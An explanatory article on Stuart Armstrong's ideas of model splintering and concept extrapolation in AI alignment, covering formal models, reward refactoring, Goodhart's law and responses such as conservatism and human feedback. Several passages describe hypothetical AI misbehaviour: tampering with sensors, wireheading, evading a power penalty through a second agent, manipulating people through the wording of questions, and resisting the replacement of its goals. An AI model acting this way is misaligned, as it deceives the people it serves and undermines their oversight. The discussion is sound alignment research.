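# Model splintering and concept extrapolation

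## What model splintering is and how it relates to Goodhart's law

Model splintering is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. People have to state goals using concepts ("make people happy", "put the red blocks in the left bin"), and those concepts come from an incomplete picture of the world. When the situation changes or the picture improves, the features that made a concept clear may no longer occur together, which makes any goal based on that concept ambiguous. The mathematician and philosopher Stuart Armstrong named the problem in 2020. His proposed remedy, which he calls concept extrapolation, is to extend the old concept and the goal built on it safely into the new situation.

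Armstrong's usual illustration uses two imaginary kinds of object from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are smooth red cubes that don't glow and contain palladium. If a sorter sees only these objects, each feature (a property that a model of the world keeps track of, such as colour or texture) predicts all the others, so she can sort by colour, shape or touch and get the same result. Now suppose she gets a red, furred egg that doesn't glow and contains vanadium. *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides Armstrong made in 2021, shows this object with a question mark, next to a blegg and a rube. It shares three features with bleggs and two with rubes, but counting them this way assumes that every feature matters equally. If the factory wants vanadium, the object is a blegg. If the factory is sorting toys by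 colour, it's a rube. The sorter's perfect record doesn't show which feature she should use, because until now they all gave the same answer.

Armstrong thinks that most of the words people use to state their values are labels for bundles of correlated features, not names for anything fundamental. He says honour has already splintered. Accounts of it include reputation, chastity, personal integrity, the privileges of rank and a readiness for vengeance, which seem to a modern reader to have little in common. Yet most people in an honour culture would have said that honour was one definite thing. Armstrong asks how badly things would have gone if the ancient Greeks had built an AI and Homer had programmed it to increase people's honour. In a companion case, Charles Babbage programs a Victorian AI to protect women, at a time when a person's gender determined far more about dress, property, voting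 and work than it does now. Under the rules of the exercise, an adviser can't tell Homer to replace his concept with modern ones, since those will splinter too, but has to tell him how best to extend the concept he has.

Armstrong expects the concept of happiness to splinter in the future. A happy person today usually has friends, health, some freedom of action and worthwhile things to do. She also has a carbon-based body, a continuous stream of experience and a sense of identity, which are so reliably present that nobody thinks to mention them. Armstrong is confident that a being could be happy without a carbon-based body. He says there is no answer yet to whether it could be happy without continuity of experience, and that people will have to choose whether to keep that feature in the concept. He doesn't think all choices are equally good, and says the concept should not include statues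 of happy people.

These choices have higher stakes than definitions normally do. If a psychologist decides that people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, lack "true happiness", the psychologist has at worst defined the term oddly. If an AI with the goal of increasing happiness uses the same definition, it could sacrifice those people's contentment for anything it does count as happiness. Armstrong's instinct is to broaden the concept to include them, and to find another term for the state of a program that prints "I am happy" forever.

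### Four terms

In 2022 Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman separated four ideas they had previously conflated, and defined them using two more basic terms. A world-model consists of the features an agent uses, the situations they cover, and the probabilities that link them. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or outcome. Designers build or train the agent to make that number large, so the reward function is the agent's goal in mathematical form.

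Model splintering is the breakdown of features or concepts when one world-model replaces another. In value splintering, or reward splintering, a value or reward function becomes ambiguous or invalid because the features it depends on have splintered. Concept extrapolation extends a concept from the world-model where it was defined to another. Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to the concepts that values or rewards depend on.

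The broader pair of terms exists because safety methods also rely on concepts that are not values. For example, one proposal for keeping an AI from amassing power uses a formula to penalise it for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The formula tracks power well enough in ordinary situations, but Armstrong constructed a case in which the AI uses a second agent to get around it, and the formula no longer tracks power. An AI that could extrapolate the concept of power would not depend on the formula.

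The difficulty of extrapolating a concept varies widely from case to case. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Armstrong gives a car in a new colour as an easy case, since it is still a car. The concept of energy changed somewhat with relativity but remained recognisably continuous with the earlier one. The everyday notion of temperature split into the physicist's derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the felt sensation of hot and cold. Air and fire, as the ancient Greeks conceived them, have no real successor, though the prediction that a rock tossed into a pond will fall still holds.

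Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called out-of-distribution behaviour, which is what a system does in situations unlike those it was trained on. Armstrong's slides present this as the current machine-learning version of splintering, but the two differ slightly. If engineers train a classifier on black cats and white dogs and then show it a white cat, the classifier is out of distribution, but nothing inside it has changed, including its features. Splintering in the strict sense also requires a new world-model, the system's or somebody else's, in which colour and species are separate. When a reader raised a similar objection, Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since whatever helps with one problem may help with the other. That seems right for an agent already in trouble, but it's less convincing for prevention, because engineers would watch the environment for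 out-of-distribution situations and the system's own updates for splintering.

### From Oxford to Aligned AI

Armstrong developed the idea at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for research on large-scale risks to humanity, and published his main essays on it online in 2020 and 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that Gorman had met him while she was living in San Francisco, and the company grew out of that meeting. It was incorporated on 13 December 2021, according to its entry in the British company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)*. It launched publicly in February 2022, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*, which describes it as a benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose besides profit. Gorman became chief executive, and she told EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* that the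 money came from bootstrapping and angel investors. The register listed the company as active in 2024, and Aligned AI (2025) was still posting on social media that November.

The founders planned to sell alignment as a service for limited AI systems first, so that the methods would be in wide use before anyone built a far more capable system. In a public Q&A in March 2022, Armstrong repeated the company's belief that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". Some readers of the launch announcement who knew his earlier work asked what had changed to make the problem look solvable. He answered that it felt central in a way that other approaches had not, and that he and his colleagues had already generated some of the key concepts.

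### Why study the step from one imperfect model to the next

Much theoretical work on AI starts from an ideal and then approximates it. The best-known ideal is AIXI, a mathematical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its observations and that no real computer could run. Armstrong thinks this is the wrong way to approach values, because there is no ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover a complete moral theory and anti-realists hope to construct one, but neither camp has a theory that a programmer could implement or a procedure for producing one. People do have a partial list of moral rules of thumb and some sense of what counts as a reasonable extension of them, and Armstrong proposes to build on these.

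He also argues that nothing in AIXI's algorithm marks when a goal may have lost its meaning. If AIXI encountered the evidence for quantum mechanics, it would move probability from programs that mimic classical physics to programs that mimic quantum physics. This is the same operation it performs after every observation, even though a goal stated in classical terms might no longer mean anything after this shift. With hindsight, a statistician can always redescribe the change as ordinary Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in the light of evidence). But this requires having had the missing feature from the start, and the original problem was what to do without it.

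An ideal can also cover more than the task requires, or too little. A morality valid in every possible universe is harder to find than one for the actual universe, and a factory robot that sorts bleggs doesn't need a theory of bleggness if people remove most of the odd objects first. But a supposedly complete space of hypotheses may exclude something that turns out to be real.

Value extrapolation also differs from Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, despite the similar name. Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the person, deriving values from what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong wants to extrapolate the features and concepts themselves, which requires no theory of human psychology, at least at the outset.

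On AXRP, Armstrong's favourite example of extending partial rules well is the route from the American declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women. The result contradicts what its drafters meant, yet he sees a fairly straight line from one to the other. But the people who call it a success hold the values that came out of it. Armstrong concedes the general point that judging whether a concept has extrapolated well is itself a value judgement, which has to extrapolate too. Humans also extend their values among others of roughly equal power who can push back, and a very capable AI might face no such check. When a reader raised this, Armstrong replied that he didn't put much weight on the human record except as something to investigate. His case for studying transitions survives both points, because there is still no ideal, but they leave open whether the transitions can go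 well without one.

### Is splintering the root of Goodhart's law?

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. AI researchers often cite it because a reward function is a measure that a machine treats as a target.

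One can argue that splintering underlies Goodhart's law. People reward a proxy because it has correlated with what they care about. Suppose an AI gets more reward as carbon dioxide readings from a worldwide network of detectors fall. Throughout training, the same actions lower both the readings and the actual concentration, so the training data cannot show which of them is the goal. The two may later separate because the situation changes, as when detectors drift with age, or because the AI tampers with the detectors. The AI can then lower the readings while the concentration rises. On this account, optimising the proxy does harm only because the proxy and the goal no longer go together.

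Armstrong wrote about Goodhart's law in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), before he had a word for splintering. He made the link explicit in his slides from a May 2021 summit, one of which applies splintering to ten problems. Next to "Goodhart problems" he wrote that the equation between the measure used and the desired behaviour splinters. Wireheading, where an AI takes over its own reward signal, has a separate line with "reward channel" in place of the measure. Armstrong therefore presents Goodhart's law as one application of splintering among ten, which is a weaker claim than calling splintering its root.

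It's also too strong for the facts. Researchers commonly sort Goodhart failures into four types, and splintering fits them unequally.

Extremal Goodhart failures fit the idea of splintering best. A firm finds that output rises with hours worked, between thirty and fifty hours a week, and then demands a hundred. The rule held in the range the firm observed, but a hundred hours is outside it. Causal failures fit too. A barometer predicts the weather, but pushing the needle to "fair" doesn't stop the rain. The intervention breaks the correlation, and Armstrong explicitly counts breaks caused by the agent's own choices as splintering (he wants extra caution about them). Adversarial failures, where other people exploit the measure, fit in part. Call-centre staff paid per call may start hanging up early, and then the number of calls no longer correlates with good service. But if a contestant enters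 a noisy competition fifty times to win by luck, that isn't splintering, because the relationship between scores and quality hasn't changed.

That last case belongs with the fourth type, regressional failure, and this is where the "root" claim breaks down. Let a candidate's score S be its true value V plus independent noise N, with V and N both drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. About one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more. What should one expect of a candidate who scores exactly 4? Value and noise enter the score in the same way, so neither has a better claim to the 4 than the other, and each contributes half on average:

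E[V | S = 4] = 4 × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N)) = 4 × 1/2 = 2.

Someone who picks this candidate expecting a value of 4 will get 2 less than that on average, even though no new situation or feature has appeared and the relationship between score and value has not changed.

Selecting top scorers makes rare cases common, but the old world-model already predicts those cases correctly. Anyone who knew the two variances would have forecast 2. The correction is to discount the score, which doesn't require deciding what "value" means. This type is not always mild, though. If the noise has much heavier tails than the value, the most extreme scores are nearly all noise, and picking the very top scorers gains almost nothing over picking at random.

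Splintering can also happen without Goodhart's law. The concept of honour splintered over centuries without anyone having to maximise a measure of it. Splintering and Goodhart's law therefore overlap, but neither contains the other. Many of the failures that worry AI researchers most, including the tampered detectors, involve both.

Armstrong saw early that the idea of splintering might apply too broadly. In 2020 he said he could connect almost every recent post he had read on AI safety to it, which was not necessarily a good sign, because cure-alls cure nothing. On AXRP he was just as wary of his own mathematics, saying that "universality properties in maths are cheap and easy" and that he didn't know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. The call centre example supports his worry. When the staff hang up early, everybody still knows what good service is, so it is natural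 to say that a correlation has broken while the concept is fine. Armstrong and Gorman accept that kind of description as equivalent to their own. But if every broken correlation counts as a splintered concept, calling a Goodhart failure "splintering" adds only a name, unless the new description also gives an AI some way to detect the break before acting on the wrong half of the correlation.

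## How a reward becomes ambiguous when the world-model changes

For an AI to notice that a correlation beneath its goal has broken, someone has to specify what changes when one world-model replaces another. Armstrong attempted this in August 2020. The difficulty is that models take so many forms. Some move in discrete time-steps, Newtonian mechanics runs in continuous time, and general relativity makes time part of the geometry. What they have in common, he noticed, is that knowing some facts lets you work out others, at least with some probability. He therefore writes a model as

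M = {F, E, Q}.

F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E would exclude speeds near that of light. Q gives the probability Q(E₁ | E₂) that the situation belongs to the set E₁ given that it belongs to E₂.

A feature is just a label and a set of possible values. Temperature and the frequency of a beam of light can both be any positive number, so their sets of values are identical. Only Q distinguishes them, by relating temperature to pressure and volume. Armstrong uses conditional probabilities for Q because many good models don't give unconditional ones. The ideal gas law, for example, lets you calculate a gas's temperature from its pressure, volume and amount, but it doesn't give the probability that the gas has a particular volume.

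### Refining a model

A refinement is a new model M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗} that covers everything M did and is better by some stated criterion, such as accuracy or simplicity. Armstrong checks the coverage with a map q, which takes new environments back to the old ones they correspond to. It has to reach every old environment, and several new ones may map to the same old one. But q need not apply to all of E∗. It applies to a part that he labels E∗₀, and the rest of E∗ consists of situations that the old model didn't cover. To compare the two models' predictions, one translates the new probabilities into the old terms:

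Q∗₀(E₁ | E₂) = Q∗(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)).

Here q⁻¹(E₁) means all the new environments that map into E₁. If Q∗₀ is at least as good as Q, then M∗ is a refinement.

Armstrong's main example is the move from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, to van der Waals' equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R (in these two equations only) the gas constant. The constants a and b differ from gas to gas. b is the volume that a mole of the molecules takes up, and a reflects how strongly they attract each other. Armstrong mentions only the molecular volume as a new feature, though the equation needs both.

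For one mole of gas at 0 °C in 22.4 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1 atmosphere whatever the gas is. Van der Waals' equation gives about 0.995 for carbon dioxide and 1.001 for helium, so the ideal model was nearly right. If the same mole is compressed into one litre, the ideal law gives 22.4 atmospheres, while van der Waals' equation gives 19.8 for carbon dioxide and 22.9 for helium. The van der Waals model has a separate case for each gas in the 22.4-litre container, and q maps them all to the ideal model's single case by dropping a and b. The compressed gas was outside the ideal model's range, so q doesn't have to map it to anything.

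Under Armstrong's formal definition, this kind of split, from one coarse environment into several finer ones, isn't enough for splintering, although he called one reader's description of splintering in those terms a good summary. For example, if an AI's goal is to keep the pressure in a tank below some limit, the goal stays the same when the AI switches to van der Waals' equation, because pressure means the same thing in both models.

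### One training record, many rewards

Let R now be a reward defined on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward R∗, written in the new model's features, that agrees with R wherever R applied:

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗)) for every e∗ in E∗₀.

The equation puts no limit on R∗ anywhere else, and that is where the ambiguity comes from.

Suppose a supervisor looks only at colour and rewards an AI for counting red objects. Every training object is an ordinary rube or blegg. The AI also tracks texture, shape and whether the object is dark. It scores each property (red, smooth, cube and dark) as 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. Here are three rewards the AI could have learned, with the value each gives to the training objects and to two new ones.

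| Object | Count red | Count cubes | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue smooth dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red furred glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The rule in the last column penalises redness, the very property the supervisor was rewarding, and its training record is still perfect. There are infinitely many others. Any weighted sum

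α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark

gives a rube 1 and a blegg 0 as long as the four weights add up to 1. It gives the blue cube 1 − α, and α can be any number, so the training record puts no constraint at all on what a blue cube is worth. The red egg gets α. Non-linear rules fit as well. Multiplying red by cube gives both of the new objects 0.

A reward can have the wrong sign on a feature and do no harm while the correlations hold. Suppose the AI can see only that an object is red. If every red object in its world-model is a rube, it infers the other three properties and expects a reward of 1, even under the rule that penalises red. If 10 per cent of red objects are instead furred glowing eggs, the expected reward falls to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. At 50 per cent, it falls to zero.

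For the same reason, new features alone need not splinter a reward. Once the AI tracks four properties, it can describe a blue cube, but if Q∗ gives blue cubes probability zero, all the candidate rewards agree on everything that can happen. Finer colour distinctions need not splinter the reward either. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, the old "red" becomes "red or reddish-purple", which still picks out exactly the rubes.

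*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a less clear-cut case, in which an AI's reward depends on one feature of its interactions with people. The AI starts to track whether the person was in a good mood beforehand, which improves its predictions without making the reward ambiguous. When it later starts to track smiling, it finds in its old data that smiles match the reward almost perfectly. The rewarded feature has now splintered, because the reward might have been for the original feature, the smile or some mixture of the two. The reward itself has not splintered, because the two features are still so highly correlated.

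That is a looser use of "splinter" than in 2020, when Armstrong tested a feature by imagining a reward for having it and checking whether that reward splintered. His example was total rest mass, which splinters in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. In Newtonian mechanics, the mass of a box of gas is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, adding up the rest masses of the molecules gives a different answer from taking the rest mass of the whole box, which also includes the energy of the molecules' motion.

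### Ruling out contrived refactorings

Armstrong shows that it is useless to define a reward as splintered whenever two of its refactorings disagree about something that could happen, because adding one ordinary object can then splinter it. Suppose a world has a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, and we add one more perfectly normal rube, palladium included. "Count red objects" is a refactoring of the original reward. So is "count red objects, except this one", because the extra object wasn't in the old environments and the equation for refactoring doesn't cover it. The two rewards disagree about the new rube, so by this definition the reward has splintered. Letting the training run for a few more seconds has the same effect.

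The trick resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour that applies to green things examined before some future date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. On the podcast AXRP, Armstrong advised ignoring extensions that flip for no reason, as people do with empirical hypotheses of this kind, unless the evidence suggests a flip.

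The formalism admits only "natural" refactorings of R. A refactoring R∗ is natural if it approximately agrees with R on the old environments, if it has a simple definition in terms of R and the new features, and if those features are themselves simple to define. M∗ splinters R if R has several natural refactorings that differ by more than some tolerance. A more technical version, also from August 2020, counts R as splintered whenever it doesn't have exactly one natural refactoring, so it also covers the case where there is none.

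Armstrong admits that the definition is full of weasel words. Simplicity depends on which features one starts with, and he thinks it matters a lot whether one adds temperature itself or its distance from a standard value. Suppose all the training took place at exactly 0 °C, or 273.15 kelvin, and the added feature is the distance from 0 °C. The rule "the old reward minus the distance" is then very simple, and it matches the old reward throughout training. If the added feature is temperature in kelvin instead, the same rule has to include the number 273.15, which looks arbitrary.

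The error tolerance is also left unspecified. If smiles match the reward in 99 cases out of 100, then "reward smiles" counts as a refactoring if the tolerance is 1 per cent, but not if it is 0.1 per cent. A second threshold sets how far two refactorings must differ before the difference matters. Armstrong suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with a degree of splintering, which helps with the thresholds but still leaves the choice of vocabulary to whoever builds the system.

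### Why the AI should check back to its training

Ordinary refactoring is transitive. If a second reward agrees with the first on the old environments, and a third agrees with the second, then the third agrees with the first there too. Natural refactoring isn't transitive, which matters in practice.

Suppose an AI trains in an environment where every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg. It tracks only colour, and its reward counts red objects. If it moves to an environment where colour and shape vary independently, but still tracks only colour, the one natural way to extend its reward is to keep counting red objects. If it then starts to track shape, that is still the only natural extension, because the reward it has been using gave blue cubes nothing. But if it goes directly from its training model to its final one, there are two natural refactorings of the reward, "count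 red" and "count cubes", and the training data support them equally.

The AI settled on one answer in the middle step only because it had no feature for shape and so couldn't represent the other answer. If it had started to track shape before leaving the training environment, both answers would have been available when the correlation broke. So whether the AI notices the ambiguity depends on the order in which it happens to learn things.

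Armstrong's remedy is to use a model of the training environment to check for splintering, rather than the reward the AI most recently settled on. To do this, the AI has to redescribe old data using features it didn't have at the time, as the AI in *Reward splintering for AI design* does when it searches its data for smiles. That isn't always possible. If nobody recorded which metal the training objects contained, an AI that later learns the metal matters can't tell whether metal and colour were correlated in training.

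### The category-theory version

*Generalised models as a category* (2021) is Armstrong's attempt to put the same ideas on a more rigorous footing. A category, in mathematics, is a collection of objects together with arrows between them, which mathematicians call morphisms and which one can chain together to get further arrows. Here the objects are models. A morphism between models M₀ and M₁ is a relation r that links environments in one to environments in the other, and for any set A of environments in M₀ and any set B in M₁ it has to satisfy

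Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)) and Q₁(B) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(B)).

Armstrong pictures probability flowing along the links, so any probability that leaves one set must arrive at the environments linked to it. If the old model gives "low-pressure gas" a probability of 0.6, and the new model splits this into low-pressure helium at 0.5 and low-pressure carbon dioxide at 0.1, both conditions hold.

This version is more flexible because a relation can link many environments to many others and be read in either direction, whereas the map q runs only from new environments to old ones. Refining a model and coarsening it become the same relation read in opposite directions. A chain of model changes also counts as a single change. Armstrong showed that when the two conditions hold, one can construct an underlying model that has both sets of features, and the original two models are consistent facets of it.

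However, the conditions are too strict for ordinary learning. Suppose new evidence rules out an environment that had probability 0.2. Nothing in the new model links to it, so the first inequality becomes 0.2 ≤ 0, which is false. Yet Armstrong listed Bayesian updating as a simple example of a morphism in his May 2021 slides. In the same slides, he acknowledged that the formalism makes poor use of features and doesn't account for improvements to Q, so it doesn't make transitions between models easy to understand. Leaving out improvements to Q is a serious gap because, by his own account, most model changes are refinements followed by such improvements. In July 2021 he began to allow imperfect correspondences between models.

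*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), written by a category theorist, concludes that there is little category theory to apply until someone decides what the morphisms are. Armstrong had considered several kinds of imperfect morphism, but none captured the updates he cared about. One problem is that a relation records only whether two environments are compatible, while the models use probabilities. The essay tentatively proposes replacing relations with a joint probability distribution over both models' features, from which one could recover each original model. With the right morphisms, mathematicians might prove that some procedure for updating a model is safe, or that no procedure could be, but nobody had such theorems in 2022.

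Armstrong also had reservations. In a footnote to the 2021 essay he wrote that he was "not fully sold on category theory", although working within it forced him to think carefully, and he later told a commenter that the exercise had shown him how general relations could connect models. On AXRP in September 2022 he doubted whether it was more than a thinking tool, mainly because it is so general. One can easily construct toy worlds in which concepts extrapolate well and others in which they can't. Concepts extrapolate well in a world where reality is defined in terms of the concepts one cares about and the everyday versions are approximations of them. Physics turned out to be mostly like that. Human values didn't develop from a single well-defined function, and he thinks how well they extrapolate is much more a question for experiment than for theory. He was reassured, though, that he could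 express any change of world-model in the mathematics, however strange.

### Two objections from readers

For the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs, a white cat can splinter the goal of labelling cats without introducing any new feature. This is because E is part of the model, and Armstrong counts enlarging E while keeping F fixed as a kind of refinement. One reader wanted to keep going out of distribution separate from splintering, since the classifier's F and Q stay the same when it sees the white cat. The reader also pointed out that one can describe any system as having a fixed F by assigning all its changes to Q, so whether the features have changed depends partly on how one describes the system.

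The reader's practical point, that the two causes need different countermeasures, holds up better. Engineers can improve a system's surroundings, but that won't stop it from revising its own model. To guard against harmful revisions, the reader proposed defining the reward only on features that every later model must keep, namely raw sensor readings and commands to the machine's moving parts. Such a reward can't lose its features, but an AI can satisfy it by tampering with the sensors. Armstrong replied that he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself once it suspected trouble, ideally without anyone switching it off.

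Another reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave them there. The natural extension of its reward treats the rube on display like any other rube, so the robot takes it out and sorts it. The correct rule is "sort the rubes, except this one", which is the kind of rule Armstrong introduced naturalness to exclude. The reader thought the robot could solve this by deferring to people when its reward splinters, provided it tracks enough of the world to notice that something is different.

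That condition is hard to meet. If the robot has no feature for being on display, it sees just another rube and has no reason to ask anyone. If it does have the feature, "sort red objects that aren't on display" is a short rule that fits the training data, so the reward splinters and the robot has grounds to stop and ask. But "sort red objects unless it's Tuesday" is just as short, and it fits the data just as well if no training took place on a Tuesday. The robot can't learn from any measure of simplicity that the display case matters and the day of the week doesn't. It needs some idea of what the people in the factory want.

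## Detecting an ambiguous reward and choosing how to extend it

Before a robot can stop and ask, it has to notice that the rewards consistent with its training now lead to different actions. Armstrong's test for this uses the earlier example of an AI that was rewarded for clicks on "I'm happy with that interaction" and found that this reward matched people's smiles. Clicks and smiles stop matching when the AI meets people who smile and leave before filling in the survey, or bored people who click at random. Getting clicks and getting smiles are then different tasks, and the reward has splintered.

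Armstrong first gives each candidate reward r (a reward function that fits the training data) a weight,

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)).

Here d(r, R) is how far r departs from the given reward R on the labelled data, and c(r) is how complicated r is to express. "Reward clicks" fits perfectly, so d is 0, and if c is 0.7 its weight is about 0.5. "Reward smiles" fits slightly less well, but with a d of 0.1 and a c of 0.6 it gets the same weight. Next, let m(r) be the expected value of r if the AI did nothing but maximise r. The measure of splintering is

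Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

The first term adds up the most the AI could achieve on each candidate reward if it optimized each one separately. The second is the most that a single policy can achieve for the weighted mix. The difference is the value lost by compromising among the candidates, and it is zero if one policy is best for all of them.

Suppose both candidate rewards have a weight of 0.5 and the AI has only two policies. One scores 1 on clicks and 0 on smiles, and the other scores 0 on clicks and 1 on smiles. The first term is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Either policy scores 0.5 on the mix, so the measure is 1 - 0.5 = 0.5. If the AI then learns to hold conversations that leave nearly everyone smiling and willing to click, scoring 0.9 on both rewards, it also scores 0.9 on the mix, and the measure drops to 0.1.

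The two candidates still disagree about the person who smiles and leaves. Only the AI's options have changed, so the measure tracks conflict between the things the AI could do, which is reasonable for deciding when to worry. But greater ability can raise the measure again. If the AI finds a way to generate clicks itself, scoring 10 on clicks and 0 on smiles, the first term becomes 5.5, the mix is worth 5, and the measure is 0.5 again. Armstrong would have the AI treat its reward as splintered when the measure exceeds some threshold, which he doesn't specify.

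New knowledge can also repair a reward. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker. In training it earned a reward of 1 for enforcing the law and 1 for making people happy, but it never faced both tasks at once, so its reward is undefined the first time they conflict. If it later forms the concept of what its programmers approve of, it may see both rewards as instances of that concept and work out a more general reward.

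### Satisfying several candidates at once

Armstrong's first response to a splintered reward is conservatism, or seeking outcomes that are acceptable under every serious candidate reward. Another cautious design, the quantiliser, picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. Armstrong objects that nothing in such a design indicates when to change the percentage, whereas splintering shows when to become careful.

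One simple way to combine the candidate rewards is to add the logarithms of their scores. Suppose policy A scores 1 on clicks and 0.1 on smiles, and policy B scores 0.5 on both. A has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.5, but B has the higher sum of logarithms, −1.39 to −2.30, because a logarithm falls steeply as a score nears zero. On AXRP, Armstrong pointed out that people already have diminishing returns of this kind. He thinks the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out, but that most of the answers people might give would leave a world with both art and living humans.

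He also called the recipe a placeholder, with good reason, because its result depends on where each scale has its zero. If the smile scale starts one unit lower, so that 0.1 becomes 1.1 and 0.5 becomes 1.5, A wins by 0.10 to −0.29, although the policies are the same. The recipe also can't reconcile opposite rewards. An AI can serve a wish for paperclips and a wish for human flourishing by producing some of each, but it can't compromise between a reward that counts extreme suffering as good and one that counts it as bad.

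Another way to keep one goal from outweighing the rest is to judge an AI on many separate requirements, each with its own data, measure of failure and threshold, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose in *Alignment via Generalization*. A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating ordinary drivers and another for avoiding collisions in rare hazards. Once the car meets the imitation threshold, imitating better gets no extra credit, so it can't make up for collisions.

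The basic version measures only the share of requirements the system fails, so a disastrous failure counts no more than a narrow one. A second version gives larger failures more weight by squaring the excess. Under Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's simplest test, 3,506 freshly drawn requirements are enough to measure, to within 0.1 and with 95 per cent confidence, how much worse the system does on the full range of requirements than on those used in training. But somebody has to supply a range of requirements that represents what people want, and they leave that problem open.

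### Asking people, until the answers stop helping

The AI can also ask people questions that distinguish between rewards that fit the data well but are hard to satisfy together. For example, it could ask how much the smiling customer who left without clicking was worth. In a 2022 talk, Gorman and Armstrong presented value extrapolation as a defence against wireheading, and a reader asked where the AI's decision to consult people would come from. If the AI is still trained on an external reward, and can get more of it by seizing it than by asking about it, the AI has no incentive to ask, and the splintering measure doesn't provide one. Designers would have to build the habit of asking into the AI and make sure that further training didn't remove it.

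Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, makes a broader version of this complaint. He considers asking for labels on ambiguous data a shallow idea, but one worth implementing. It would help people specify which concept they meant, but only once somebody knew how to make a very capable AI pursue a chosen concept, and he doesn't think the method sheds much light on that. Gorman replied, in a passage Soares quotes, that giving AI a strong understanding of human values is probably the harder problem, and that some of the methods may carry over from simple systems. She called this "a hopeful statement". Soares seems right that an AI could notice an ambiguity without caring about it, whereas the formula for splintering assumes that the AI's behaviour follows from its candidate rewards.

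Asking people how to extend the reward has a limit even for an AI that wants to ask, because the wording of a question can change the answer. "May I protect people from distress?" and "May I adjust people's moods without telling them?" could describe the same plan and get opposite answers. An AI that can predict both answers is close to choosing its own reward and having people approve it. Armstrong suggests giving the AI questions labelled as manipulative or honest, and having it prefer the honest ones. But the AI would then have learned the concept of manipulation from examples too, and a sufficiently capable AI will find questions that all pass as honest and still lead to whichever answer it chooses. Armstrong concludes that people then have nothing left to teach the AI, because it either already knows any lesson they could give or knows it could have got them to teach the opposite.

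People also have no existing preference on some questions, so feedback can't reveal one. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people hold but haven't spelled out, where more feedback helps, from preferences that are undefined. On AXRP he complained that many people thought human feedback was central to his approach, when he regards it as a stopgap for current systems.

In the long run he expects the AI to extend its reward, its labelled data and its notion of manipulation by its own judgement, guided by people's preferences about their preferences, which he calls meta-preferences. These include consistency, respect for the individual, simplicity and analogy with other values. For instance, if people value happiness as an inner state, the AI should follow the feeling rather than the smile when the two differ. Where the meta-preferences are ambiguous too, it should settle for a conservative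 mix and accept that there is nothing more to learn. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, likewise expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, though he rejects the view that people need to build AIs they would trust as dictators of the universe.

Armstrong thinks corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down, is itself an extrapolated concept. People are familiar with well-intentioned human assistants, but somebody has to extend that idea to an assistant far more capable than its employer. So on his view, a corrigible AI could leave the hard questions to its operators, but defining corrigibility for it would still require extrapolation.

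He also sees a difference in method. Many approaches to corrigibility, including his own earlier ones, replace one utility function (a numerical statement of an agent's goals) with another. An agent that expects this may have reason to prevent or steer the replacement, so the designer has to cancel that incentive. In concept extrapolation, the agent has a single process for extending its values, and each change should make sense in hindsight as the agent learning more about what it valued all along.

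### Protecting what never varied in training

Conservatism protects only the features included in the candidate reward functions. One reader asked Armstrong to imagine very stupid humans who train an AI to judge rooms with chess boards in them and then release it into the world. Armstrong answered that an AI aware of how fragile human values are would behave much more cautiously. The reader still wanted to know whether the AI would need a list of every value people might have.

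Armstrong's 2020 formalism includes an attempt to do without the list. An AI that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones might replace them all with smiling robots, because everyone in its training data, happy or sad, was human. To discourage this, he scores a situation e by how normal it would have been in training,

R_M(e) = log Q(e),

where Q(e) is its probability under the training model. Then he combines this score with the training reward R as

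(max R − R) × R_M.

The product doesn't work. The table compares it with a sum, R + a log Q, for invented probabilities and two values of a.

| Situation | R | Q | Product | Sum, a = 0.1 | Sum, a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy human | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Sad human | 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Smiling robot | 1 | 0.000000001 | 0 | −1.07 | 0.79 |

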